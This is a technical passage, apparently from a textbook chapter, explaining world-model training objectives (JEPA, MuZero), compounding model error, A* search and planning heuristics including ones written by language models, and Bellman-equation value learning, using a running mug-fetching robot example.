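The second approach drops the decoder. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, encodes both the present and the next observation and compares the results in latent space. Researchers in this area call the encoder's output an embedding. With $z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t)$ and $\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$, the basic loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

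This means the model doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree, but the loss has a trivial solution. If the encoder turns every image into the same vector, the predictor can achieve zero loss by always outputting that vector. Researchers call this *collapse*. For the mug robot, "hall, empty gripper" and "hall, mug in gripper" would have the same embedding, and every plan, including doing nothing, would appear to reach the goal.

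Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used a common guard. They hid patches of a video clip $x$ and trained the model to predict the embeddings of the missing parts, taking the targets from the full clip $y$:

$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar E(y)) \rVert_1.$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and $\Delta$ marks where the missing patches were. The targets come from $\bar E$, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a moving average of $E$'s weights. The stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ prevents training from adjusting the targets directly to make them easier to predict.

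This first stage used over a million hours of internet video and no actions, so it didn't yet produce a world model in the sense used here. The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with actions as input, on less than 62 hours of robot video. Freezing the encoder also guards against collapse, because training can no longer make it produce the same output for every input. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, planned grasping and pick-and-place movements for robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. People gave it the goals and subgoals as images.

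According to Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, the theory behind moving averages and stop-gradients remains limited, because together they generally don't minimize any well-defined objective. Their alternative trains encoder and predictor together and adds one term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

$Z$ is a batch of embeddings. SIGReg projects them onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a bell curve with a fixed spread. If all embeddings are equal, every projection has zero spread and the penalty is large. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies checking one direction at a time, because a distribution that matches the target along every direction also matches it as a whole. The check is approximate because SIGReg samples only 1,024 directions.

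The main experiment compared the models' planning success on four simulated tasks after training on a fixed set of recordings without rewards. The two closest competing methods were PLDM, which also trains its encoder from scratch but needs a seven-term loss, and DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder that other researchers had trained on about 124 million images.

| Task | Result for LeWorldModel |
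|---|---|
| Push-T (push a block into a target position) | beat both; success rate 18% higher than PLDM's |
| Reacher (move a two-jointed arm to a target position) | beat both |
| OGBench-Cube (move a cube with a robot arm in 3D) | slightly behind DINO-WM |
| Two-Room (move between two rooms) | behind both |

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did worst on the simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg may be the cause, because it spreads the embeddings over many dimensions while the dot's movement varies in only a few. The developers ran these comparisons themselves on small tasks, so we can't infer from them how the methods would rank on a real robot.

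A JEPA discards detail that it cannot predict. To find out what LeWorldModel had kept, its developers trained a decoder afterward. Decoded rollouts preserved the overall scene but lost some fine detail, such as the angle of the gripper. The developers also measured how much the prediction error rose after an impossible event. It rose clearly when an object jumped to a new place, but the rise was not statistically significant when an object suddenly changed color. The embedding may still encode color, but that would need to be checked separately for a goal such as "bring the red mug".

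A JEPA may also discard information that is hard to predict but important for planning. If people open and close the kitchen door at random, the encoder can lower its loss by leaving out the door's state, but a robot that has to pass through the door needs that information. The model may therefore fail at new goals that depend on events it could not predict during training, or on details too fine for the embedding.

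### Predicting only what the planner uses

*MuZero*, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, predicts neither images nor embeddings of images. It turns the observation into a hidden state and applies a sequence of $K$ actions to it, one after another. At each step it outputs a reward $\hat r_k$, a value $\hat v_k$ and a policy $\hat\pi_k$. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

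$$\mathcal{L}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell_r(\hat r_k, r_{t+k}) + \ell_v(\hat v_k, G_{t+k}) + \ell_\pi(\hat\pi_k, \pi_{t+k})\Big],$$

where each $\ell$ measures an error. The targets are the reward $r$ that the agent received, the return $G$ that followed (in a board game, the final result), and the action probabilities $\pi$ that came out of a tree search. No later observation appears anywhere in the loss, so the hidden state needn't resemble a chessboard and its changes needn't follow the rules of chess. Any internal rules will do if they lead to the right rewards, values and moves.

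MuZero set a new state of the art on Atari video games. It also played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without being given their rules, which its predecessor AlphaZero had needed.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a theory of why this can work. A model is a pair $m = (r, p)$ of rewards and transition probabilities. For a policy $\pi$, it defines a *Bellman operator*, which takes any function $v$ that scores states and computes a one-step lookahead:

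$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big],$$

where $A$ is an action drawn from $\pi$ and $S'$ is the next state under $p$. A second model $\tilde m$ defines its own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Now choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of scoring functions $\mathcal{V}$. The two models count as *value equivalent* for that choice exactly when their lookaheads never differ:

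$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi[v](s) = \mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) \quad\text{for every state } s, \text{ every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

A value-equivalent model can still predict the wrong state. Suppose the robot is in the hall and the mug is in the kitchen. A learned model predicts that driving to the kitchen will put the robot in the office, with the mug in the office too. The true and predicted next states both have a remaining cost of 2 (grasp, then return to the hall), so the lookahead gives $1 + 2 = 3$ in both cases. If the model's other predictions are correct, it is value equivalent to the true environment for every policy when $\mathcal{V}$ contains only this goal's cost function.

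Suppose the goal is now to hold the mug in the office. From the false next state, the robot would only have to grasp the mug, so the model's total cost for fetching it is 2, while the true cost is 4. If a colleague offered to bring the mug for a cost of 3, the robot would turn the offer down. Adding the new goal's cost function to $\mathcal{V}$ rules this model out, because the two sides of the equation are no longer equal.

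Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The more policies and functions the two sets contain, the fewer models remain equivalent, and with all of them only the true model is left. They also bound how fast it happens. With known rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the remaining transition tables form a set of dimension at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big).$$

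The mug example has nine states and four actions, and an impossible action leaves the state unchanged. With $m = 4$, the bound is 252 for two value functions, 144 for five and 0 for nine. A model that gives the right lookahead for nine sufficiently different value functions must therefore have the true transition probabilities, so value equivalence no longer offers any saving.

The argument for value equivalence rests on the limited capacity of networks. Grimm and colleagues show that when a network is too small to represent the true model, training it to fit the observed transitions as closely as possible can miss a value-equivalent model that it could represent exactly. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also argues that ordinary model learning may involve effort on aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

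Later results don't settle which target is best. DreamerV3's developers report that it outperforms MuZero on 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation, but the two agents differ in much more than their losses, and MuZero's developers released no code. The DreamerV3 paper credits EfficientZero with the best scores on a version of the benchmark limited to about two hours of play per game, but cautions that EfficientZero's different handling of game levels makes comparison difficult. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026), EfficientZero improves on MuZero in this low-data setting partly by adding a consistency objective, which trains predicted hidden states to agree with encoded ones. EfficientZero therefore combines the second and third targets. None of these experiments compares all three targets using the same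 data, network size and planner.

### How errors compound

Whatever the target, a rollout feeds each prediction back in as the input for the next. Zidan and colleagues list the resulting *compounding error* among the persistent problems of learned world models. A simple calculation treats each step as right or wrong, assumes that errors are independent, and assumes that one error spoils the rest of the rollout. If each step is right with probability $p$, then $n$ steps are all right with probability $p^n$:

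| Right at each step | 3 steps (the mug plan) | 16 steps (a DreamerV3 rollout) | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 97% | 85% | 60% |
| 97% | 91% | 61% | 22% |

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A model would have to predict each step correctly 99.997 percent of the time to have an even chance of completing a rollout that long without an error. The Dreamer agents use much shorter rollouts and estimate the rewards beyond them with a value function.

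Prediction errors are rarely independent from one step to the next. In some systems, small errors shrink over time. For example, a ball that rolls into a bowl ends up at the bottom even if the model had its starting point slightly wrong. Errors can also grow, because a wrong prediction may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse.

Training for single steps doesn't fully solve the problem. The PlaNet paper points out that a network of limited capacity that is best at predicting one step may not be best at predicting many, although a perfect one-step model would be. Hafner and colleagues developed an extra loss on multi-step predictions, which improved several model designs, although the final PlaNet agent didn't need it. Dreamer 4's developers traced some of the drift to the form of the network's output. Earlier models of its type predicted the difference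 between data and noise, which is full of fine detail, and small errors in it built up from frame to frame. When the developers computed the loss on clean latent states instead, a standard measure of the statistical distance between generated and real video fell from 326 to 151.

### What a model error costs

A wrong prediction matters to an agent only through the decisions it leads to. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the effect of model error on value. It assumes that

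- the world and the model are both Markov decision processes with the same states, actions and discount $\gamma < 1$;
- all rewards lie in a range of width $R$;
- the model's reward is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_R$, in any state and for any action;
- the model's probability for any set of next states is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_P$, again in any state and for any action.

Then for every policy $\pi$ and every state $s$, the value $\hat V^\pi$ that the model predicts satisfies

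$$\big|\hat V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s)\big| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof compares the two values over one step of the rollout. The immediate rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. Errors in the model's next-state probabilities add at most $\gamma\epsilon_P R/(1-\gamma)$, because values span at most $R/(1-\gamma)$. Any remaining difference is the gap at the next step, multiplied by $\gamma$. If $D$ is the largest gap in any state, then $D \le \epsilon_R + \gamma\epsilon_P R/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the bound. An agent that follows the best policy according to its model loses at most twice this bound compared with the truly best policy.

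The square in the last term makes the bound grow quickly as the horizon gets longer. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, with $\epsilon_R = 0$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.01$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the bound from 0.9 to 99, while the largest possible value increases only from 10 to 100, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

Learned models seldom meet the lemma's assumptions. Training lowers the *average* error on situations in the data, but the lemma needs a limit on the error everywhere, and planners tend to find the situations where the error is large. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The model that confused the kitchen with the office had the largest possible transition error, $\epsilon_P = 1$, and still predicted the cost of the original task exactly. This is possible because, as the proof shows, transition errors do harm only when they move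 probability between states of different value.

### Why a convincing picture is a poor test

Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of capability in world models. A *plausible* model preserves the temporal, spatial or physical structure that matters to the task. A *controllable* model also predicts how interventions change that structure. An *actionable* model leads to measurable gains, for example in planning or policy training. People often judge a world model by watching its output, which can make these levels hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues argue that visual plausibility alone doesn't show that a model captures the effects of a robot's actions or that it improves decisions.

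The Dreamer 4 paper describes a test in which a person tried to complete 16 Minecraft tasks inside several world models, using a mouse and keyboard. Oasis, an earlier model, generates video that looks like the game, but when the player had placed a few blocks of a wall, it filled in large structures that nobody had built. Large buildings are likely to appear in recordings of Minecraft, but the player's actions would not have produced one. The player completed 5 of the 16 tasks in the larger version of Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4. Hafner and colleagues, who developed Dreamer 4, ran the comparison and chose the tasks.

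They also withheld the agent's current task from the part of the network that predicts the next frame. Otherwise, a model with the input "fetch the mug" could learn to predict a mug in the gripper whatever the robot did. They trained that part on a uniform sample of the recordings, without giving extra weight to successful attempts, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

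Assran and colleagues observe that researchers have often evaluated video-generating models for robots on visual quality instead of planning, perhaps because planning by generating video takes so much computation. In *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) call for metrics that prioritize physical consistency over pixel fidelity.

For the mug robot, a test of control would run the model twice from the same image, once with the command to close the gripper and once with the command to leave it open, and check that only the first rollout ends with the mug off the counter. A test of usefulness would count how many mugs the robot fetches with and without the model, given the same computing time. Neither test requires the model to produce images. LeWorldModel plans without producing any, and its success can still be measured by how often the block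 reaches its target.

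## Estimating the distance to a stated goal

Even with a perfect world model, a planner can't try every sequence of actions, so it must decide which predicted states to explore first. When the goal is a stated condition, planners usually use a heuristic $h(s)$, which estimates the remaining cost from state $s$. The simplest heuristic counts the goal facts that are not yet true. At the start of the mug problem, the robot is already in the hall but isn't holding the mug, so the count is 1, while the true cost is 3.

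### A* search

*Best-first search* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet expanded. Expanding a state means generating the states its actions lead to. A*, a best-first search that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, ranks the states on the list by

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s),$$

where $g(s)$ is the cost of the cheapest path to $s$ that the search has found so far. The sum estimates the total cost of a plan that goes through $s$. A* repeats three steps:

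1. Take the state with the smallest $f$ off the list.
2. If it satisfies the goal, return the path that led to it.
3. Otherwise expand it, and add each resulting state to the list if it is new or if this path to it is cheaper than the previous one.

With goal counting, the start of the mug problem has $f = 0 + 1 = 1$. The kitchen and the office are each one action away and leave two goal facts unmet, so both have $f = 1 + 2 = 3$. If A* happens to expand the kitchen first, grasping the mug gives $f = 2 + 1$, and driving back reaches the goal with $f = 3 + 0$. If it expands the office first, it expands one useless state before the kitchen.

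A* returns a cheapest plan whenever the heuristic is *admissible*, which means that $h(s) \le h^*(s)$ for every state, where $h^*(s)$ is the true remaining cost. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose A* is about to return a plan of cost $C$, although the best plan costs only $C^*$. Some state $n$ on the best plan must still be on the list, and A* has already found the cheapest path to the first such state. Therefore

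$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n) \le g(n) + h^*(n) = C^* < C.$$

The goal state that A* is about to remove from the list has $f = C$, so A* would have removed $n$ first. If the heuristic overestimates, $f(n)$ could be larger than $C$, and A* might return the worse plan.

Checking admissibility directly requires knowing $h^*$. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, instead use two conditions that each concern only one state or one action. The heuristic must be 0 in every goal state, and it must be *consistent*: for every action of cost $c$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$,

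$$h(s) \le c + h(s').$$

A consistent heuristic falls by at most the cost of each action along any plan. Since it is 0 at the goal, its value at the start cannot exceed the cost of the plan, so it is admissible. An admissible heuristic need not be consistent. One that gives 3 for the start of the mug problem and 0 everywhere else is admissible, but it falls by 3 when the robot makes a move that costs 1. Consistency also ensures that $f$ never decreases along a path, so A* never has to expand the same state twice.

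*Greedy best-first search* ignores $g$ and expands the state with the smallest $h$. It often finds a plan much sooner, but the plan may be longer than necessary. *Satisficing* planning accepts any valid plan, while *optimal* planning requires a lowest-cost one.

### Ignoring what actions undo

A program can compute a heuristic automatically by solving an easier version of the problem. If the easier version only removes obstacles, every plan for the original problem still works in it, so its lowest-cost solution cannot cost more than the original's. The cost of that solution is therefore an admissible estimate.

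*Delete relaxation* applies this idea to STRIPS operators by ignoring their delete lists, so a fact that becomes true stays true. In the mug problem, driving to the kitchen adds "robot in kitchen" but no longer deletes "robot in hall", so the robot is in both rooms at once. When it grasps the mug, both goal facts are true. The relaxed plan therefore has only two actions and omits the trip back.

The cost of an optimal relaxed plan, written $h^+$, is 2 from the start and 3 from the office. This improves the search because the office now has $f = 1 + 3 = 4$, so A* reaches the goal at $f = 3$ without expanding the office.

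Finding the cheapest relaxed plan is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in every case. One can see why from a problem in which each action costs 1 and makes several goal facts true. Choosing the fewest actions that cover all the goals is the set cover problem, a classic NP-hard problem, and ignoring deletes doesn't help with it. Practical heuristics therefore approximate $h^+$. Two of them start by estimating the cost of making each fact $p$ true from state $s$:

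$$\mathrm{cost}(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \text{ is true in } s,\\ \min_{a \text{ adds } p}\big[c(a) + \mathrm{cost}(\mathrm{pre}(a))\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{pre}(a)$ is the set of facts that action $a$ requires. The *h-max* heuristic takes the cost of a set of facts to be the highest cost of any member, while *h-add* uses the sum over all members. Both treat the goal as a set of facts. The *FF* heuristic, from the planner of the same name, extracts a relaxed plan by working backward from the goal, choosing a low-cost action for each fact it needs and counting each action once. This plan does not always have the lowest possible cost.

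All three give 2 at the start of the mug problem. To see how they differ, suppose the robot has to bring a mug, a spoon and a plate from the kitchen counter, and can carry them all at once. The real plan takes five actions: the drive to the kitchen, three grasps and the drive back. H-add counts that first drive once for each object, whereas h-max counts only the actions for one object.

The last column of the table comes from *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026), which reports results for greedy best-first search with many standard heuristics on 720 benchmark tasks. Without heuristic guidance, the search solved 116 of them.

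| Heuristic | Estimate for three objects (true cost 5) | Always admissible? | Tasks solved of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-max | 2 | yes | 153 |
| $h^+$ | 4 | yes | 214 |
| Unmet goals | 3 | no | 334 |
| FF | 4 | no | 350 |
| h-add | 6 | no | 352 |

The most accurate estimate doesn't necessarily help a planner solve the most tasks. $h^+$ takes so much computation per state that a planner solves far more tasks by simply counting unmet goals. This comparison also puts h-max and $h^+$ at a disadvantage because greedy search doesn't benefit from their admissibility.

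With $n$ objects on the counter, the true cost is $n + 2$ and $h^+$ is $n + 1$, but h-max is 2 for every $n$. In *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, Helmert and Mattmüller (2008) found the same pattern in standard benchmarks. The value of $h^+$ usually stayed proportional to the true cost, while the family of heuristics that includes h-max could underestimate it by arbitrarily large factors.

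### Landmarks and pattern databases

A *landmark* is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan, or an action that every plan must include. Every plan for the mug includes driving from the hall to the kitchen, grasping the mug, and driving from the kitchen to the hall. Counting 1 for each of these three action landmarks gives an estimate of 3, which is exact.

A program first has to find the landmarks, however, and deciding exactly whether something is a landmark is as hard as planning. A common shortcut is to remove an action and check whether the relaxed problem still has a solution. This finds the drive to the kitchen and the grasp but misses the drive back, because the relaxed problem can be solved without it, so the estimate is 2 again. Counting landmark facts can also overestimate the distance if one action makes several of them true.

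A *pattern database* simplifies the problem by keeping only some of the variables, called the *pattern*. The program calculates the exact distance to the goal from every state of the simplified problem, stores the distances in a table, and looks them up during the search. The estimates are admissible because every plan for the full problem also solves the simplified one. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

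For the mug, a pattern containing only the robot's room gives 0 at the start, because the robot is already in the hall. A pattern containing only the mug's place gives 1, for the grasp. Neither accounts for the robot having to be next to the mug to grasp it. A pattern with both variables gives the correct value of 3, but it contains every variable in the problem. The number of table entries grows exponentially with the number of variables in a pattern, so planners combine many small patterns.

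Adding the estimates of several patterns can count the same action more than once. *Cost partitioning* prevents this by dividing each action's cost among the patterns into shares that add up to no more than the real cost. In the mug problem, the robot pattern can have the full cost of each drive and the mug pattern the full cost of each grasp. The sum is then 1 at the start and 2 from the office, where the true cost is 4. Helmert and Mattmüller found that additive pattern databases and $h^+$ usually give estimates proportional to the true cost, but that estimates from non-additive pattern databases can fall arbitrarily far below it.

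### When a good estimate isn't enough

In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2008) tested whether A* would be fast if its heuristic were accurate enough. They used a hypothetical heuristic that is always too low by a small constant $c$, except that it never goes below 0. This is far more accurate than any heuristic a planner could normally compute.

With an exact heuristic, every state on a best plan has $f = C^*$, and A* can follow one such plan to the goal. If the estimates are all too low by 1, those states have $f = C^* - 1$, and A* has to expand all of them to rule out a cheaper plan before it can return one of cost $C^*$. This is a serious problem when there are many best plans.

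In the Gripper domain, a robot with two arms carries $n$ balls from one room to another. It can take the balls in any order, so a huge number of states lie on at least one optimal plan. Helmert and Röger prove that if $n$ is even and the error is 1, A* must expand three fewer than half the reachable states. With 20 balls, that is about 122 million states. If the error is 3 or more, A* has essentially no advantage over a search without a heuristic. They prove similar results for an elevator domain and for stacking blocks. With an error of 1, moving the top block of a 15-block tower to the bottom requires more than 103 million expansions.

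Ira Pohl had proved in 1977 that A* needs only a linear number of expansions when the error is constant, but he assumed a single goal state and no more than one path to any state. Planning problems commonly violate the second assumption. Helmert and Röger proved their theorems for families of tasks that they chose, and they left the average case open. They recommend improving other parts of the search, for example by recognizing that the balls are interchangeable. Their result applies only to optimal planning. The FF planner, which does not guarantee optimal plans, solved all 20 standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds, while two leading optimal planners could solve no more than eight.

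Delete relaxation can also fail to detect a *dead end*, a state from which no plan reaches the goal. This weakness affects satisficing planners too. Suppose each drive uses one battery charge and the robot has only one left. It can reach the mug but cannot return. In the relaxed problem, the charge never runs out, so the estimate is still 2.

The Spanner domain has dead ends of this kind. A worker walks along a one-way corridor, picking up spanners on the way to a gate with loose nuts. Each spanner can tighten only one nut, but in the relaxed problem a spanner stays usable forever, so one seems enough for all the nuts. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested six standard heuristics on 90 Spanner tasks. Search with each heuristic solved 30 tasks, the same number as search without one.

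### Heuristics written by language models

The standard heuristics work in any domain, so they can't use facts specific to one domain, such as that each spanner works only once. A specialist can write a heuristic for one domain, but this takes time. Corrêa and colleagues had language models write these heuristics instead. They gave a model a PDDL description of the domain, the domain's smallest and largest training tasks, sample heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a list of common mistakes. The model had to return a heuristic as a Python function.

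The researchers sent each prompt 25 times, ran the resulting functions on the training tasks with greedy best-first search, and kept the one that solved the most tasks. The search uses the function only to decide which state to expand next, so a bad function can slow the search but cannot make the planner return an invalid plan.

They then tested the chosen functions on 720 tasks from eight domains, many of them much larger than the training tasks. For example, the largest block-stacking task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test. The best functions came from the model DeepSeek R1.

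| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan (Python) | 120 |
| FF | Pyperplan (Python) | 243 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan (Python) | 373 |
| FF | Fast Downward (C++) | 295 |
| h-add | Fast Downward (C++) | 324 |
| Learned statistically for each domain | Fast Downward (C++) | 371 |

The comparison within Pyperplan is the cleanest because only the heuristic changes. R1's functions solved 49 more tasks than h-add, and 40 of those come from Spanner, where R1's function adds a million to the estimate if there aren't enough spanners. In the other seven domains together, R1's functions solved 303 tasks and h-add solved 294, although h-add ran on a much faster planner. In Floortile, R1's functions solved only 4 tasks, compared with 14 for h-add. Functions from the other four language models solved between 214 and 305 tasks in total.

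*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) extends the approach to problems that are hard to express in PDDL and that people describe in the programming language Rust instead.

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, sought a heuristic so good that the planner no longer needs to search. Their planner uses *hill climbing*, which moves from each state to one with a strictly lower estimate and never goes back. With $h^+$, hill climbing fails immediately in the mug problem because the estimate is 2 in the hall, 2 in the kitchen and 3 in the office, so no first move lowers it. A heuristic that also counted the trip back would give 3, 2 and 4, and would lead the robot straight to the goal.

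Whenever hill climbing got stuck on a training task, a program gave the language model the state where it stopped, along with the heuristic's estimates for that state and its successors. The model then wrote a new version of the heuristic. On 900 test tasks, the final heuristics solved 623 on average with hill climbing alone. The 2025 method, rerun with the same newer model, solved 573 with greedy best-first search and 430 with hill climbing. It generated 25 heuristics per domain, while the new method needed 3.4 on average. Of 2,700 test runs, only one failed because hill climbing got stuck. The other failures were due to the time limit.

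Gestrin and Seipp used language models to write heuristics that work in any domain. They repeatedly had the models modify C++ programs and kept the more successful variants. The best program solved 368 of 720 test tasks, compared with 352 for h-add. The researchers chose which programs to highlight by their test results, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The best program was also a variant of FF. The models weren't shown FF, so they presumably remembered it from their training data.

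None of these heuristics is reliably admissible, so they cannot guarantee optimal plans. Phung and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model write programs that choose patterns for pattern databases. A poor choice makes the estimates less informative, but they remain admissible. With A*, the resulting heuristics solved 61 of 210 tasks, while the best standard method solved 75. The difference came entirely from Miconic, an elevator domain, where they solved 4 tasks and the standard method solved 20.

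LeanPlan, the system that Pereira and colleagues built, allows the model to write any heuristic but requires a proof that it is consistent and gives 0 at the goal. The model writes both in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For Miconic, it produced

$$h(s) = 2W + R + F,$$

where $W$ is the number of passengers still waiting, $R$ is the number in the elevator, and $F$ is the number of other floors where the elevator still has to stop. Each waiting passenger has to get in and out, each passenger in the elevator has to get out, and each floor requires at least one move. No action can reduce the total by more than 1, so the heuristic is consistent.

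With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281 of 900 tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. The Spanner domain again accounts for most of the difference, with 72 tasks against 30, but LeanPlan still leads 209 to 191 without it. To rule out that the model remembered published solutions, the researchers created three new domains, where LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. Developing a heuristic and its proof cost about $17 per domain on average.

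The proofs cover every task that meets the conditions LeanPlan checks beforehand, including tasks far larger than those in training. But they apply only to the PDDL description, so a provably optimal plan can still fail if the description omits something that matters, such as the kitchen door.

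## Learning from outcomes how good a state is

A heuristic needs a stated goal, and most methods for computing heuristics also need a description of the actions in a form that a program can simplify. Many agents have neither, but they do have a reward after each step and a record of what happened. From these they can learn a value function, which gives the expected return from each state under a given policy.

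### The Bellman equations

Write $G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$ for the return from time $t$. Everything after the first term is $\gamma$ times the return from the next step, so

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

Now take the expected value of both sides for an agent that is in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. By the Markov property, the expected return from the next step depends only on the next state $s'$, so it equals $V^\pi(s')$. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, call the result the Bellman equation for a policy:

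$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

An action value fixes the first action and leaves the later ones to the policy:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a').$$

For the best policy, the average over actions becomes a maximum, or a minimum if the agent counts costs:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

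Take the mug robot whose grasps succeed 80 percent of the time, and count costs with $\gamma = 1$. In the kitchen with the mug in its gripper, the robot needs one more move, so the value is 1. With the mug still on the counter, it pays 1 for a grasp. It then has the mug with probability 0.8, and otherwise is back where it was:

$$V = 1 + 0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.2\,V, \qquad\text{so } V = 2.25.$$

The value of the hall is $1 + 2.25 = 3.25$, which matches the direct count of one drive, 1.25 grasps and one drive back. The value of the office is 4.25.

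With thousands of states that depend on one another, solving by hand is hopeless. *Value iteration* starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation for $V^*$ to every state. Starting from zero, the first sweeps look like this:

| Robot's situation | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, mug in kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.25 |
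| Kitchen, mug on counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| Office, mug in kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Kitchen, mug in gripper | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After two sweeps the kitchen and the office still have the same value, so a robot in the hall couldn't choose between them. After three, the kitchen has the better value and the robot would act correctly, although most of the values are still wrong. When $\gamma$ is below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

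### Learning without a model

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't have them can follow its policy until the task ends, repeat this many times and average the results, which researchers call *Monte Carlo* estimation. If the robot starts in the hall and fetches the mug five times, and the gripper slips once, the runs take 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 steps, and the estimate for the hall is 3.2.

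*Temporal-difference* learning updates the estimate after every step instead. Let $c$ be the cost the agent has just paid and $s'$ the state it has reached. Then

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[c + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The agent treats its own estimate for the next state as a stand-in for the rest of the run, a practice known as bootstrapping. Suppose the robot's estimates ignore slips, so they are 3 for the hall, 2 for the kitchen and 1 once it holds the mug, and $\alpha = 0.1$. A slip costs 1 and leaves the robot in the kitchen, so the estimate for the kitchen rises to $2 + 0.1\,(1 + 2 - 2) = 2.1$. The estimate for the hall doesn't change until the robot next drives from the hall to the kitchen.

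Monte Carlo estimates are correct on average, but they include all the luck of each run, and the agent has to wait for the run to end. Suppose the robot starts in the office for the first time, and the gripper happens to slip twice. The run costs 6, so Monte Carlo puts the office at 6. Temporal-difference estimates vary less and can use unfinished runs. If the robot already has a good estimate of 3.25 for the hall from earlier trips, the temporal-difference target for the office is $1 + 3.25 = 4.25$, which is exactly right. But temporal-difference estimates copy any error in the next state's estimate, and they rely more heavily on the state being sufficient. If the state leaves out the battery level, the estimate for the hall mixes trips with full and nearly empty batteries. That mixture carries over into the office's estimate, even if the robot always leaves the office fully charged. Many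 systems compromise by adding up several real rewards before using an estimate.

An agent without a world model can't choose actions from state values alone, because it can't predict which state each action leads to. It usually learns action values instead.

### A value belongs to a policy

Suppose another robot tosses a coin whenever it is in the hall without the mug, and drives to the kitchen or the office accordingly. Everywhere else it acts as before. Its value for the hall satisfies

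$$V = 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2.25 + \tfrac12\,(1 + V), \qquad\text{so } V = 5.25.$$

The building, the mug and the gripper are the same, but the hall's score is now 2 worse because of what this robot will do there. Similarly, a chess position with a forced win in twelve moves may be worth very little to a beginner who won't find the moves.

A planner can choose badly when it uses values learned from an agent that behaves differently. If the careful robot learned its values from recordings of the coin-tossing robot, it would score the hall at 5.25 and might pay a colleague 4 to bring a mug that it could fetch itself for 3.25.

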